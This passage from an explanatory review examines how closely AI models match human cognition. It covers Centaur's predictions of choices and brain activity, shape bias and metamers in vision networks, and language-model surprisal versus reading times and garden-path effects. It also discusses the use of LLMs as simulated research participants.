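The brain and the network could share this information simply because both respond to the same events. If a person has just found treasure, that affects both their brain and Centaur, whose input text includes the find. Orr and colleagues argue that the scores reflect what the task requires (Marr's computational level) and are not evidence about the algorithm. They ask whether Centaur predicts brain activity better than Llama only because it predicts behaviour better.

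Binz and colleagues' detailed results lend this some support. Their predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with that hand. The team suggests that Centaur's success at predicting choices may explain this. A network that predicts which key someone is about to press contains useful information about activity in the part of the brain that controls the press, whatever process produces the prediction. But Centaur also did better than Llama in areas that respond to rewards, such as the nucleus accumbens, so movement doesn't explain all of the alignment. Researchers could test the remaining alignment by removing the part of the brain activity that the person's choices and rewards explain, then comparing the two networks again.

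A second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (p = 0.045) when the team pooled all the layers, and the difference wasn't significant in any single layer. The main aim was to check whether fine-tuning on experiments had damaged the match in an unrelated setting, and the result shows it had not.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reported in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that general language models, given some text about the two-step task but not fine-tuned on it, could also produce high correlations with the fMRI data. They didn't read the models' internal activity, so this isn't a replication of the original analysis. The result suggests that a high correlation with brain data is easier to obtain than it sounds, and is therefore weak evidence of a shared process.

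### Whether a good predictor helps to find theories

In their published paper, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, though Orr and colleagues note that an earlier draft made stronger claims. Centaur is easier to defend as a tool than as a theory, because researchers can use a predictor to find what their theories have missed even if it works quite differently from people.

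In their example, people choose between two products that experts have rated, a kind of choice that AutoCog also studied. Four experts, who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, each give a product a 1 or a 0. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy fitted the data better than the three in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better).

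The researchers then looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than this strategy did, a method called scientific regret minimisation. In the cases they describe, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. For example, people preferred product A when its ratings were 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B's were 0, 1, 1, 1. The team replaced the strict rule with a blend:

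score = σ × (reliability-first score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The reliability-first score gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and each person has their own value of σ between 0 and 1. Product A has a reliability-first score of 1.125 and two positive ratings, while product B has 0.875 and three. A scores higher in the blend if σ is above 0.8. The blend's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, but the blend is a formula that anyone can read, unlike Centaur.

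Centaur succeeded as a guide here. It helped identify choices that were predictable but unexplained, and the resulting model is simple. That model uses each person's earlier choices only to fit their parameters. So in this task, at least, the patterns that Centaur helped to find were about the ratings, not the sequence of key presses.

The team goes further and infers that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. The formula doesn't support that distinction. Multiplying it out gives a single weighted sum, in which the experts' weights are

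1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ

With a σ of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. Someone who adds up the ratings with these weights makes each choice with exactly the same probability as someone who blends the two rules. The comparison is therefore evidence against the weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that the team had given the adding strategy, but not against adding itself. Centaur helped to find a better description of the choices, and two processes fit that description equally well.

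Critics of Centaur distinguish prediction from explanation. Bowers and colleagues write that the main goal of cognitive science is explanatory theories, which successful prediction doesn't supply. Orr and colleagues call Centaur "not even wrong" because poor predictions wouldn't have refuted any claim about the mind. The fault could have been in the data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion parameters. They think Centaur can't lead to a unified theory without mechanisms expressed in psychological terms, and they recommend developing it as a practical predictor for uses where mistakes do little harm.

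That objection is stronger against Centaur as a theory than as a tool. In the product example, Centaur only had to predict well. The researchers and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the theory, which was specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong.

Da Pelo and colleagues want to measure how far a model is from human mechanisms. They call it the ascription fallacy to infer a human process from human-level results, and compare such models to aeroplanes, which fly without working like birds. Their framework, LAPITHS, lists the mechanisms in a psychological theory and gives a model credit for each one it implements. For the two-step task, a third of the credit is for learning from each result as it arrives. Another third is for planning with

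value of a spaceship = Σ P(planet | spaceship) × value of the planet

The last third is for memory, half for keeping information until the result arrives and half for being able to hold only a few items. They credit Centaur only with keeping information, which gives it one sixth of the total.

This score is weaker evidence about Centaur than it appears, because it is based on the model's general design. Centaur gets no credit for learning because its parameters stay fixed during the task. But the recurrent networks that reproduced Q-learning also had fixed parameters once trained, and they updated their value estimates in their hidden variables. Centaur gets no credit for planning because it has no explicit table of where the spaceships go. Othello-GPT has no explicit board either, yet researchers found a representation of the board in its activity and could change its moves by altering that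 representation.

LAPITHS also includes a behavioural test. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general language models information about the rewards in the two-step task and had them predict 300 human decisions. The models came close to Centaur's reported loss, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. This supports the claim that good predictions don't require Centaur's training, but the measurement is rough. The researchers used a setting meant to make a model give its most likely answer every time, then estimated each probability by asking for the same decision 150 times and counting the answers that matched. Such counts can differ greatly from the model's actual probabilities, and the researchers treat the comparison with Centaur as only descriptive.

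Researchers could test whether Centaur plans by looking for activity that represents how often each spaceship reaches each planet in the two-step task, changing it, and checking whether the predicted choices shift as the planning formula requires. If the choices did shift that way, Centaur would contain the planning mechanism that LAPITHS says it lacks. Centaur would then be closer to a cognitive model of the task, though psychologists would still have to show that people plan in the same way.

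## Comparisons with measurements of human perception and reading

Centaur learned from records of people's responses. Most image and language models learned from other things people produce, such as labels for photographs or ordinary text. Researchers compare these models with measurements of people viewing or reading the same material, such as which pictures people misidentify or how many milliseconds they spend on each word. The evidence on people is again indirect. Most of the studies compare outputs or alter inputs, but some also use the models' internal activity.

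Nobody trained these networks to predict an individual's responses, which limits what the comparisons can show. The label on a photograph doesn't record how long someone looked at it or how many people would have got it wrong. If a network's errors differ from people's, its process must differ too, but it might have learned another process if it had been trained on people's errors. The comparisons are better evidence about how far labels and text determine a network's process than about predictors trained on behaviour.

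### Shape, texture and errors

An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows both its shape and its skin texture, so a network can label the picture correctly from either. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by using an algorithm to give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and had to answer quickly so that they couldn't reason about it. They almost always named the object that matched the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, favoured the texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews this and later work.

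Texture is a useful shortcut for labelling photographs. A network called BagNet uses only small patches of an image and can't represent an overall shape, yet it made similar errors to several standard networks and was sensitive to similar features. People's preference for shape may not come from the statistics of what they see. Malhotra and colleagues found that people relied on shape even when learning new objects whose texture was the better guide, while the networks in the study did not. Training on more labelled photographs may therefore not be enough to give a network this preference.

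Researchers can also compare errors picture by picture. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 84% of pictures, their error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean they get exactly the same pictures wrong.

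Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people, and two were more accurate overall, though none came close to people on blurred pictures. The study also measured error consistency, which is how much more often two observers get the same pictures right or wrong than their accuracies alone would predict. Even for the best networks, error consistency with people was only about half as high as between two people. A network can therefore match people's accuracy while getting different pictures wrong.

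These networks date from 2021 or earlier. Among them, CLIP and networks given adversarial training (training on images with small changes designed to fool the network) relied more on shape than older networks did, but still used texture much more than people do. Wichmann and Geirhos note that newer models increasingly rely on shape, and that any verdict on whether networks are adequate models of human vision reflects only the networks available at the time. The figure of one half is therefore not a good guide to current networks.

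### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A network that names the right shape might still represent the picture quite differently from how a person does. Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 with model metamers, artificial images that each produce the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural image does. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

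To make one, researchers record the layer's activity a(x₀) for a natural image x₀, such as a photograph of a cat. They then start from another image x, usually random noise, and repeatedly change its pixels to reduce

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖²

until the two patterns of activity are almost the same. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. In a network that passes information only forwards, everything after this layer depends on the layer's activity, so the network must give both images the same label.

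Each layer discards some differences between images, and a metamer can differ from the photograph in those ways. If people discarded the same differences when they recognise a cat, they would recognise the metamer as a cat too. The method can therefore reveal a difference in representation even when a network and a person agree on every natural photograph.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how Feather and colleagues made metamers from more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could recognise many of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. The same happened with two networks that recognised spoken words. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise than any other method the team tried, but people still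 recognised them less often than the networks did.

Networks differ from each other as well as from people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that other networks struggle to recognise late-layer metamers made from standard networks, so much of what a single network ignores is peculiar to that network. This is compatible with the evidence that networks' representations are becoming more alike, because that evidence comes from natural images, and networks that agree on those can still disagree on unnatural ones.

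*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers from single networks are unrecognisable. But when the researchers adjusted one image to suit several networks, switching between them every few steps, the image could look natural and recognisable. The features that several networks share seem closer to the ones people use.

### Surprisal and reading times

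For language, researchers can compare a network with people word by word. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Apart from the choice of units, a word's surprisal is the same as a language model's loss on that word during training. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the time people need to process a word rises in proportion to its surprisal.

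The theory belongs to Marr's computational level. It concerns how probable people take each word to be, not how they work that out.

Researchers measure reading times by tracking people's eyes or by having them press a key to reveal each word (self-paced reading). They then check how much adding a model's surprisal improves a statistical prediction of these times based on simpler properties such as word length. For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

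In each of the three model families, the smallest model fitted the reading times best. Larger models fitted them less well, even though they predicted the text better. They particularly underestimated how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and names.

The amount of training matters as well as model size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found little overlap between the training data and the test stories, and concluded that such overlap did not cause large models' poorer fit.

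### Why better language models fit readers worse

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the decline to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by age 12, while the language model Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. In a sentence about Elvis Presley's birth in Tupelo, a large model likely gives "Tupelo" a high probability. Many readers don't know the fact or have forgotten it, so the word slows them down.

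The other difference is in short-term memory, since a transformer can refer back to anything in its input. When a passage is repeated, language models give the words of the second copy probabilities close to 1. People predict those words much less well, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Several studies improved the fit to reading times by restricting a model's access to earlier words or giving more weight to recent ones. The results of changing the model in these ways are stronger evidence than the finding about names, which Oh and Linzen themselves call preliminary and correlational.

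*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a different explanation. People's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs over 100 of those to prepare the movement. Readers may therefore decide to move on before they have fully worked out what the earlier words mean, and base that decision on simple statistics of neighbouring words. An n-gram model uses statistics of this kind, estimating a word's probability by counting how often it follows the one or few words before it.

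Michaelov and Levy found that, in an eye-tracking dataset, surprisal based on a word's frequency alone, or on one preceding word, correlated best with reading times. Using more preceding words weakened the correlation. They also followed the Pythia models through training and found that the models' surprisal usually matched reading times best when it was most similar to that of n-gram models. This could explain why the models' fit to reading times peaks early in training, but the evidence is correlational, and a reader with a poor memory for earlier words would produce some of the same results.

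If Michaelov and Levy are right, the mismatch has less to do with how people understand a text than with when their eyes move. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found some support for this inside the models. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the activity of each layer to get the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Across 21 models, probabilities from the inner layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as those of small models.

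The best layer depended on the measurement, with early layers matching quick responses and later layers matching slower ones. For one set of stories, adding surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of self-paced reading times by 23.6 on the researchers' scale, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. In the Maze task, where people choose which of two words continues the sentence, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last. Both sets of measurements used the same stories, so the difference must come from the task.

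Several results make it less certain that a model's layers correspond to stages of human reading. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a finding that deeper layers fit better where the grammar is difficult. Picking the best layer for each dataset also gives deeper models more chances to match by chance, as it did in the comparisons between networks' representations.

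Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, avoided this by giving each word a single number, its resolution depth:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the position of that step in the network, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. D is low if the surprisal changes mostly in the early layers and high if it keeps changing into the late layers. Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on 81,957 words from eight collections of reading times and compared D with a control that included the best single layer.

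People took longer over words with a high D than over equally surprising words with a low D. The effect was tiny, as adding D improved the prediction by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word (p = 0.001), which multiplies the average likelihood of a reading time by about 1.00026. The gain varied between collections, and when the researchers treated these as a sample of all possible collections, the average gain was no longer significant. Scrambling the order of the layers removed the benefit, and untrained networks didn't show it. So the order of a trained model's computation seems to carry some information about human reading effort, but very little beyond what surprisal provides.

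### Misleading sentences

Ordinary texts contain few sentences that test how people work out grammar. Psychologists therefore use garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm despite having asked for beef," most people assume that the girl is feeding a lamb until the word "remained" shows that somebody fed lamb to her. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so researchers can compare reading times for the same words with and without the ambiguity.

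Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, did this with 2,000 people and three types of garden-path sentence. When sentences like the one about the lamb were ambiguous, people spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the two words after it. The language model GPT-2 also gave these words about 4 bits more surprisal. But in ordinary sentences each extra bit adds only about 2 milliseconds to reading time, so surprisal theory predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

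Either surprisal theory is missing something, such as the time people take to repair a mistaken reading, or GPT-2's probabilities differ from people's. The probabilities might differ because a language model can represent several readings of a sentence at once. If the correct reading is among them, the model won't give "remained" a very low probability.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for these readings in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. They used fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", which can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. They used sparse autoencoders to divide each model's activity into features, and measured how much each feature affected the difference between the probabilities of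 the two continuations.

In Pythia's early layers, most of the influential features detected single words. One responded only to "the", and it affected the prediction even though that word doesn't indicate which reading is right. Later layers contained features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features and turned up the subject features at "bill", and moved the end of the clause to "signed". This reversed the model's preference for the misleading reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The model therefore uses grammatical distinctions that linguists also use to describe human reading, along with cues that have no grammatical role.

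Features for both readings were active at the same time, and a probe trained to identify grammatical structure also gave some probability to each. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people consider one structure at a time or several, so whether this resembles human reading depends on the theory.

### Forcing a model to commit to one reading

In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether a limit on the number of readings would produce delays as long as those of human readers. Such a limit is hard to impose on GPT-2, so they trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. They could set the number of structures, k, that a model kept after each word, from 1 to 1,000.

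Predicted delays were largest when k was between about 2 and 10, but still far shorter than people's. With k = 1, the models' structures were so poor that the models had trouble with the unambiguous sentences too. Delays were still too short after the team removed every structure that fitted the correct reading, because the model gave too high a probability to the word that resolved the ambiguity. On ordinary sentences, larger values of k fitted reading times better, the opposite of what a fixed human limit of a few structures would predict.

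The extra time may come from a step these models don't have. Timkey (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. Surprisal accounted well for the early effects of the sentences' ambiguity, but not for how much more often it made people go back and reread. GPT-2 never revises its activity for earlier words.

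Hanna and Mueller looked for something like repair in Gemma by asking it questions after the sentence. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say that the boy fed the chicken, so the mistaken reading persists. Gemma answered such questions correctly 83.3% of the time for one type of sentence and 70.9% for another. Its answers hardly depended on the grammatical features it had used earlier, and the circuits for processing the sentence and answering the question shared at most 0.2% of their features. Gemma did not seem to build new grammatical features either. The most influential features were unrelated to either reading of the sentence, and many favoured answering "yes" or "no". Those for "yes" often responded to phrases such as "of course".

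This suggests that Gemma doesn't repair its first reading or work out the sentence again, which people may do. But the search could easily have missed a repair mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how well their circuits reproduced Pythia's preference between continuations. A perfect match would score 1, but the circuits scored 0.20 on one type of sentence and 3.48 on the other. They estimate that a good match would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

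### Training a language model on reading times

None of these language models had learned from reading times. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected, which made it a predictor of reading behaviour. Their training penalty was

loss = average of (measured time − predicted time)² + λ × (change in the regression weights)²

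The predicted time is a weighted sum of the surprisals of the current word and the two before it, plus factors such as word length. Without the second term, the network could have lowered surprisal elsewhere in the sentence to artificially increase the number of milliseconds predicted for each bit of surprisal in the ambiguous part.

The team tested the network on sentences whose ambiguous verbs had not appeared in training. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human delay at the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity, depending on the type of sentence. After fine-tuning, it predicted 73% to 83%. It also fitted reading times for ordinary texts better, but became worse at predicting the texts themselves. A network fine-tuned on only one type of garden-path sentence improved on the other two types as well, so it had learned more than a response to particular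 words or one construction.

The method couldn't reproduce every kind of reading difficulty. People slow down at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked". Most psychologists attribute this to the effort of recalling "the reporter" rather than to the verb being unexpected. After training on sentences like this, the best network predicted only 22% of the delay, and most of the networks fitted ordinary reading times worse than before. Yoshida and colleagues don't know whether more data would change this. If it did, surprisal theory would be hard to refute, since researchers could train a network to give whatever probabilities would make the theory fit.

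Fine-tuning on reading times therefore removed most of the mismatch in outputs, at least for these sentences. Yoshida and colleagues didn't examine what had changed inside the network, but the network still processes each sentence in a single pass. If people's delays come partly from repairing a mistaken reading, the network reproduces those delays by giving a word a low probability, without doing the repair. Eye-tracking data could help to separate delays caused by repair from delays caused by an unexpected word, because they record the time spent first reading a word separately from the time spent going back.

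## Predictive models in place of research participants

Researchers have begun to ask language models the questions they would otherwise ask people. To simulate a survey experiment, they give the model a description of an imaginary respondent, then a message and a question. They repeat this for many respondents with each version of the message and compare the average answers. This is often much cheaper than recruiting people. The Nautilus article *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with models, compared with an estimated $375,000 with human participants.

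Whether the model has to work like a person depends on what researchers use it for. For example, a clinic that wants fewer missed appointments could have a model rate ten draft reminder letters, then try the two it rates highest on real patients. For a pilot like this, the model only has to rank the letters roughly correctly, and the trial will test whether those two work.

The clinic could also skip the trial and rely on the model's estimate of how many more patients would attend. Accurate outputs would still be enough, but the size of the effect would now matter as well as the order, and nobody would check it. The clinic would therefore need a reason to trust the estimate in a situation nobody has observed, such as evidence that the model works the way patients do.

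A psychologist might instead want to know why a letter works, for example whether it reminds people of the date or makes them feel guilty. Accurate predictions are not enough to answer this, because a model could predict attendance correctly without representing either effect, so the model's mechanism must also match the one in people.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulated participants comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the respondents. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting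 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't measure this difference in size. If three letters raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The clinic would choose the right letter but overestimate how much it would raise attendance.

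The error also matters if researchers use the model to plan a real study. A common measure of effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

If d is really 0.2, the study needs 400 people per group. If a model predicted 0.4, the researchers would recruit 100 per group and would probably miss the effect.

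*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the exaggerated effect sizes to simulated respondents who are too alike. A model that gets the difference between the averages right but produces half the true spread will double d. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in taz, points out that people who forecast experiments also overestimate effects. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

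Results are weaker for other kinds of study. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once, and found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports about 78% accuracy on the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but weaker performance on complex social issues. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A clinic would want to know about an interaction in which a letter helps young patients but puts off older ones.

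### Why interventions are the hard case

An experimenter wants to know what people would do after a change, but a model fitted to behaviour from before the change may depend on a regularity that the change removes.

Suppose half the clinic's patients are forgetful. They miss 40% of their appointments if nobody phones them and 30% if somebody does. The other patients miss 5% without a call and 4% with one. The receptionists know their patients, so they phone 90% of the forgetful ones and 10% of the others. In the clinic's records, patients who got a call missed 27.4% of their appointments, and patients who didn't missed 8.5%.

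A predictor that receives only whether the clinic phoned will learn exactly these two figures, because they give the lowest possible loss. It will also pass any test on held-out records. But if the clinic starts phoning everyone, patients will miss 17% of appointments, not the predicted 27.4%. If it stops phoning, they will miss 22.5%, not the predicted 8.5%. The calls prevent missed appointments, but the predictor's figures imply that the calls cause them. The predictor relied on the receptionists' habit of phoning forgetful people, which would end under a policy of phoning everyone or under random assignment in an experiment.

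The predictor would get both answers right if its inputs also included which patients were forgetful. With real people, researchers may not know which of their predictor's inputs are proxies for something else.

A change can also take behaviour outside the range in the training data. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, examined a method that uses a language model to turn a text description of each experimental trial into a list of numbers, then fits a regression from those numbers to people's responses. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical study of people who lose no sleep, some sleep or a lot of sleep. If researchers leave the middle group out of the training data, the regression can estimate its performance from the other two groups. If they leave out the most sleep-deprived group, the regression predicts performance like that of the middle group, whose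 descriptions are the most similar in the training data. Researchers usually hold out trials at random, which leaves examples of every condition in the training data and so mostly tests predictions within the training range. In reanalyses of several published datasets, they found that predictions outside that range could be badly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship.

Their criticism applies most directly to these regressions. GPT-4 did predict the effects of many interventions it had not seen, possibly because the interventions in survey experiments are mostly messages. The internet is full of people's reactions to messages, so a new message may still fall within the training distribution. A new tax or a new kind of job is less likely to fall within it. The lower correlations on megastudies fit this explanation, but experts also found those studies hard to predict.

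In a simulated study, experimenters usually intervene by changing the text given to the model. Centaur kept predicting choices fairly well when researchers deleted or replaced the instructions, which is a reason for caution. A model that can predict well from a person's earlier choices may respond too little when an experimenter changes the task. Researchers can check for this by running the experiment on people, just as neuroscientists can check a digital twin of brain tissue by stimulating the tissue.

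### Assistant versions predict people less well

Most studies with simulated participants use chatbots. Companies make these by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. Binz, Akata and colleagues measured how this further training affects predictions of behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They built Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, and compared the probabilities that different models assigned to the participants' responses.

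Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three families of openly available models. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models also kept getting better at predicting people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the average gap as 0.18 in language experiments, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games.

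After post-training, the model's top answer matched people's answers less often, so post-training changes which answer the model gives the highest probability, not only how high that probability is. Giving more probability to the same top answers would raise the model's loss when people's answers vary, but those top answers would match people's as often as before.

Psych-201 also tested personas, which are descriptions used to make a model answer as a particular sort of person. Adding a participant's real age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores hardly changed the predictions of that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. These details didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Richer information may help more. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes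 agents that Park built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a new study in which digital twins of individuals did not yet replicate those individuals' views.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether post-training improves a model's predictions of human decisions depends on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The post-trained model predicted better in 57 of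 71 comparisons for games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 for choices between lotteries. In bargaining, the post-trained model did better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base model did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this as a shift from how people behave towards how people think one should behave. In one-off games the two are often close. Once players have a history, they bluff and retaliate, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers tend not to approve of that. A standard form of post-training has a known best solution:

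new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward reflects the raters' approval, and β controls how far the model may move from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a 40% probability to a player retaliating and 60% to forgiving. If the reward for forgiving is 2β higher than the reward for retaliating, the odds of forgiving rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability becomes 92%.

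Binz and colleagues found a loss in every domain, including economic games, which seems to conflict with the advantage of post-trained models in one-off games. The two studies used different scores, and each transcript in Psych-201 covers a whole session, so most of its responses follow earlier ones. These differences may explain the apparent conflict. The people in Shapira and colleagues' repeated games were playing against language models, mostly without being told, and might have behaved differently towards other people.

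### Too rational, and too narrow

A model's predictions of people's behaviour can also depend on how researchers prompt it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had five models predict which of two gambles people would choose in up to 9,831 problems. A perfectly rational player would take the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. When it answered immediately, the correlation with the rule fell to 0.28. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's choices when it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys.

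In a second task, the models inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices. People doing this task also assume that others are rational, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. The model had apparently learned how people explain one another's choices, which differs from how they choose. These models date from 2024 and earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

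Simulated participants often have to make choices without a real person's earlier choices to guide them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Centaur, on a game in which players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in the right order. Players have 144 free turns, then take a surprise test on all six potions.

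The 175 human players brewed their chosen potion correctly on 40% of turns, tended to work through the different potions, and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns but did much worse on the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Centaur did worse than people during the free turns and switched potions more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human averages, but its runs didn't vary the way people vary from one another. Telling models to act like the student participants made little difference. The conclusions stayed the same when GPT-5.4 played on a website that matched the human version, so the text format was not the main cause of the differences between models and people.

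These mismatches are all in outputs, so they show that the model's process under a given prompt differs from people's, but not at which step it differs. In the retaliation example, post-training could leave the base model's whole computation in place and only change how its answers are weighted at the end. Shapira and colleagues favour an explanation like this, because a model that had lost its knowledge of people should have done worse everywhere. GPT-4o's predictions also changed a lot when it reasoned first, although its parameters were the same. Molinaro and colleagues suggest studying the models' internal representations, but did not do so themselves. A base model's better fit also does not show that it works more like a person.

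### Training and checking a model against people

Post-training can also improve predictions of behaviour when that is its aim. Training on experiments improved Centaur's predictions of people on Psych-201 tasks that were new to it, with an average d of 0.28. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments, which also improved predictions for studies outside the training data (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025).

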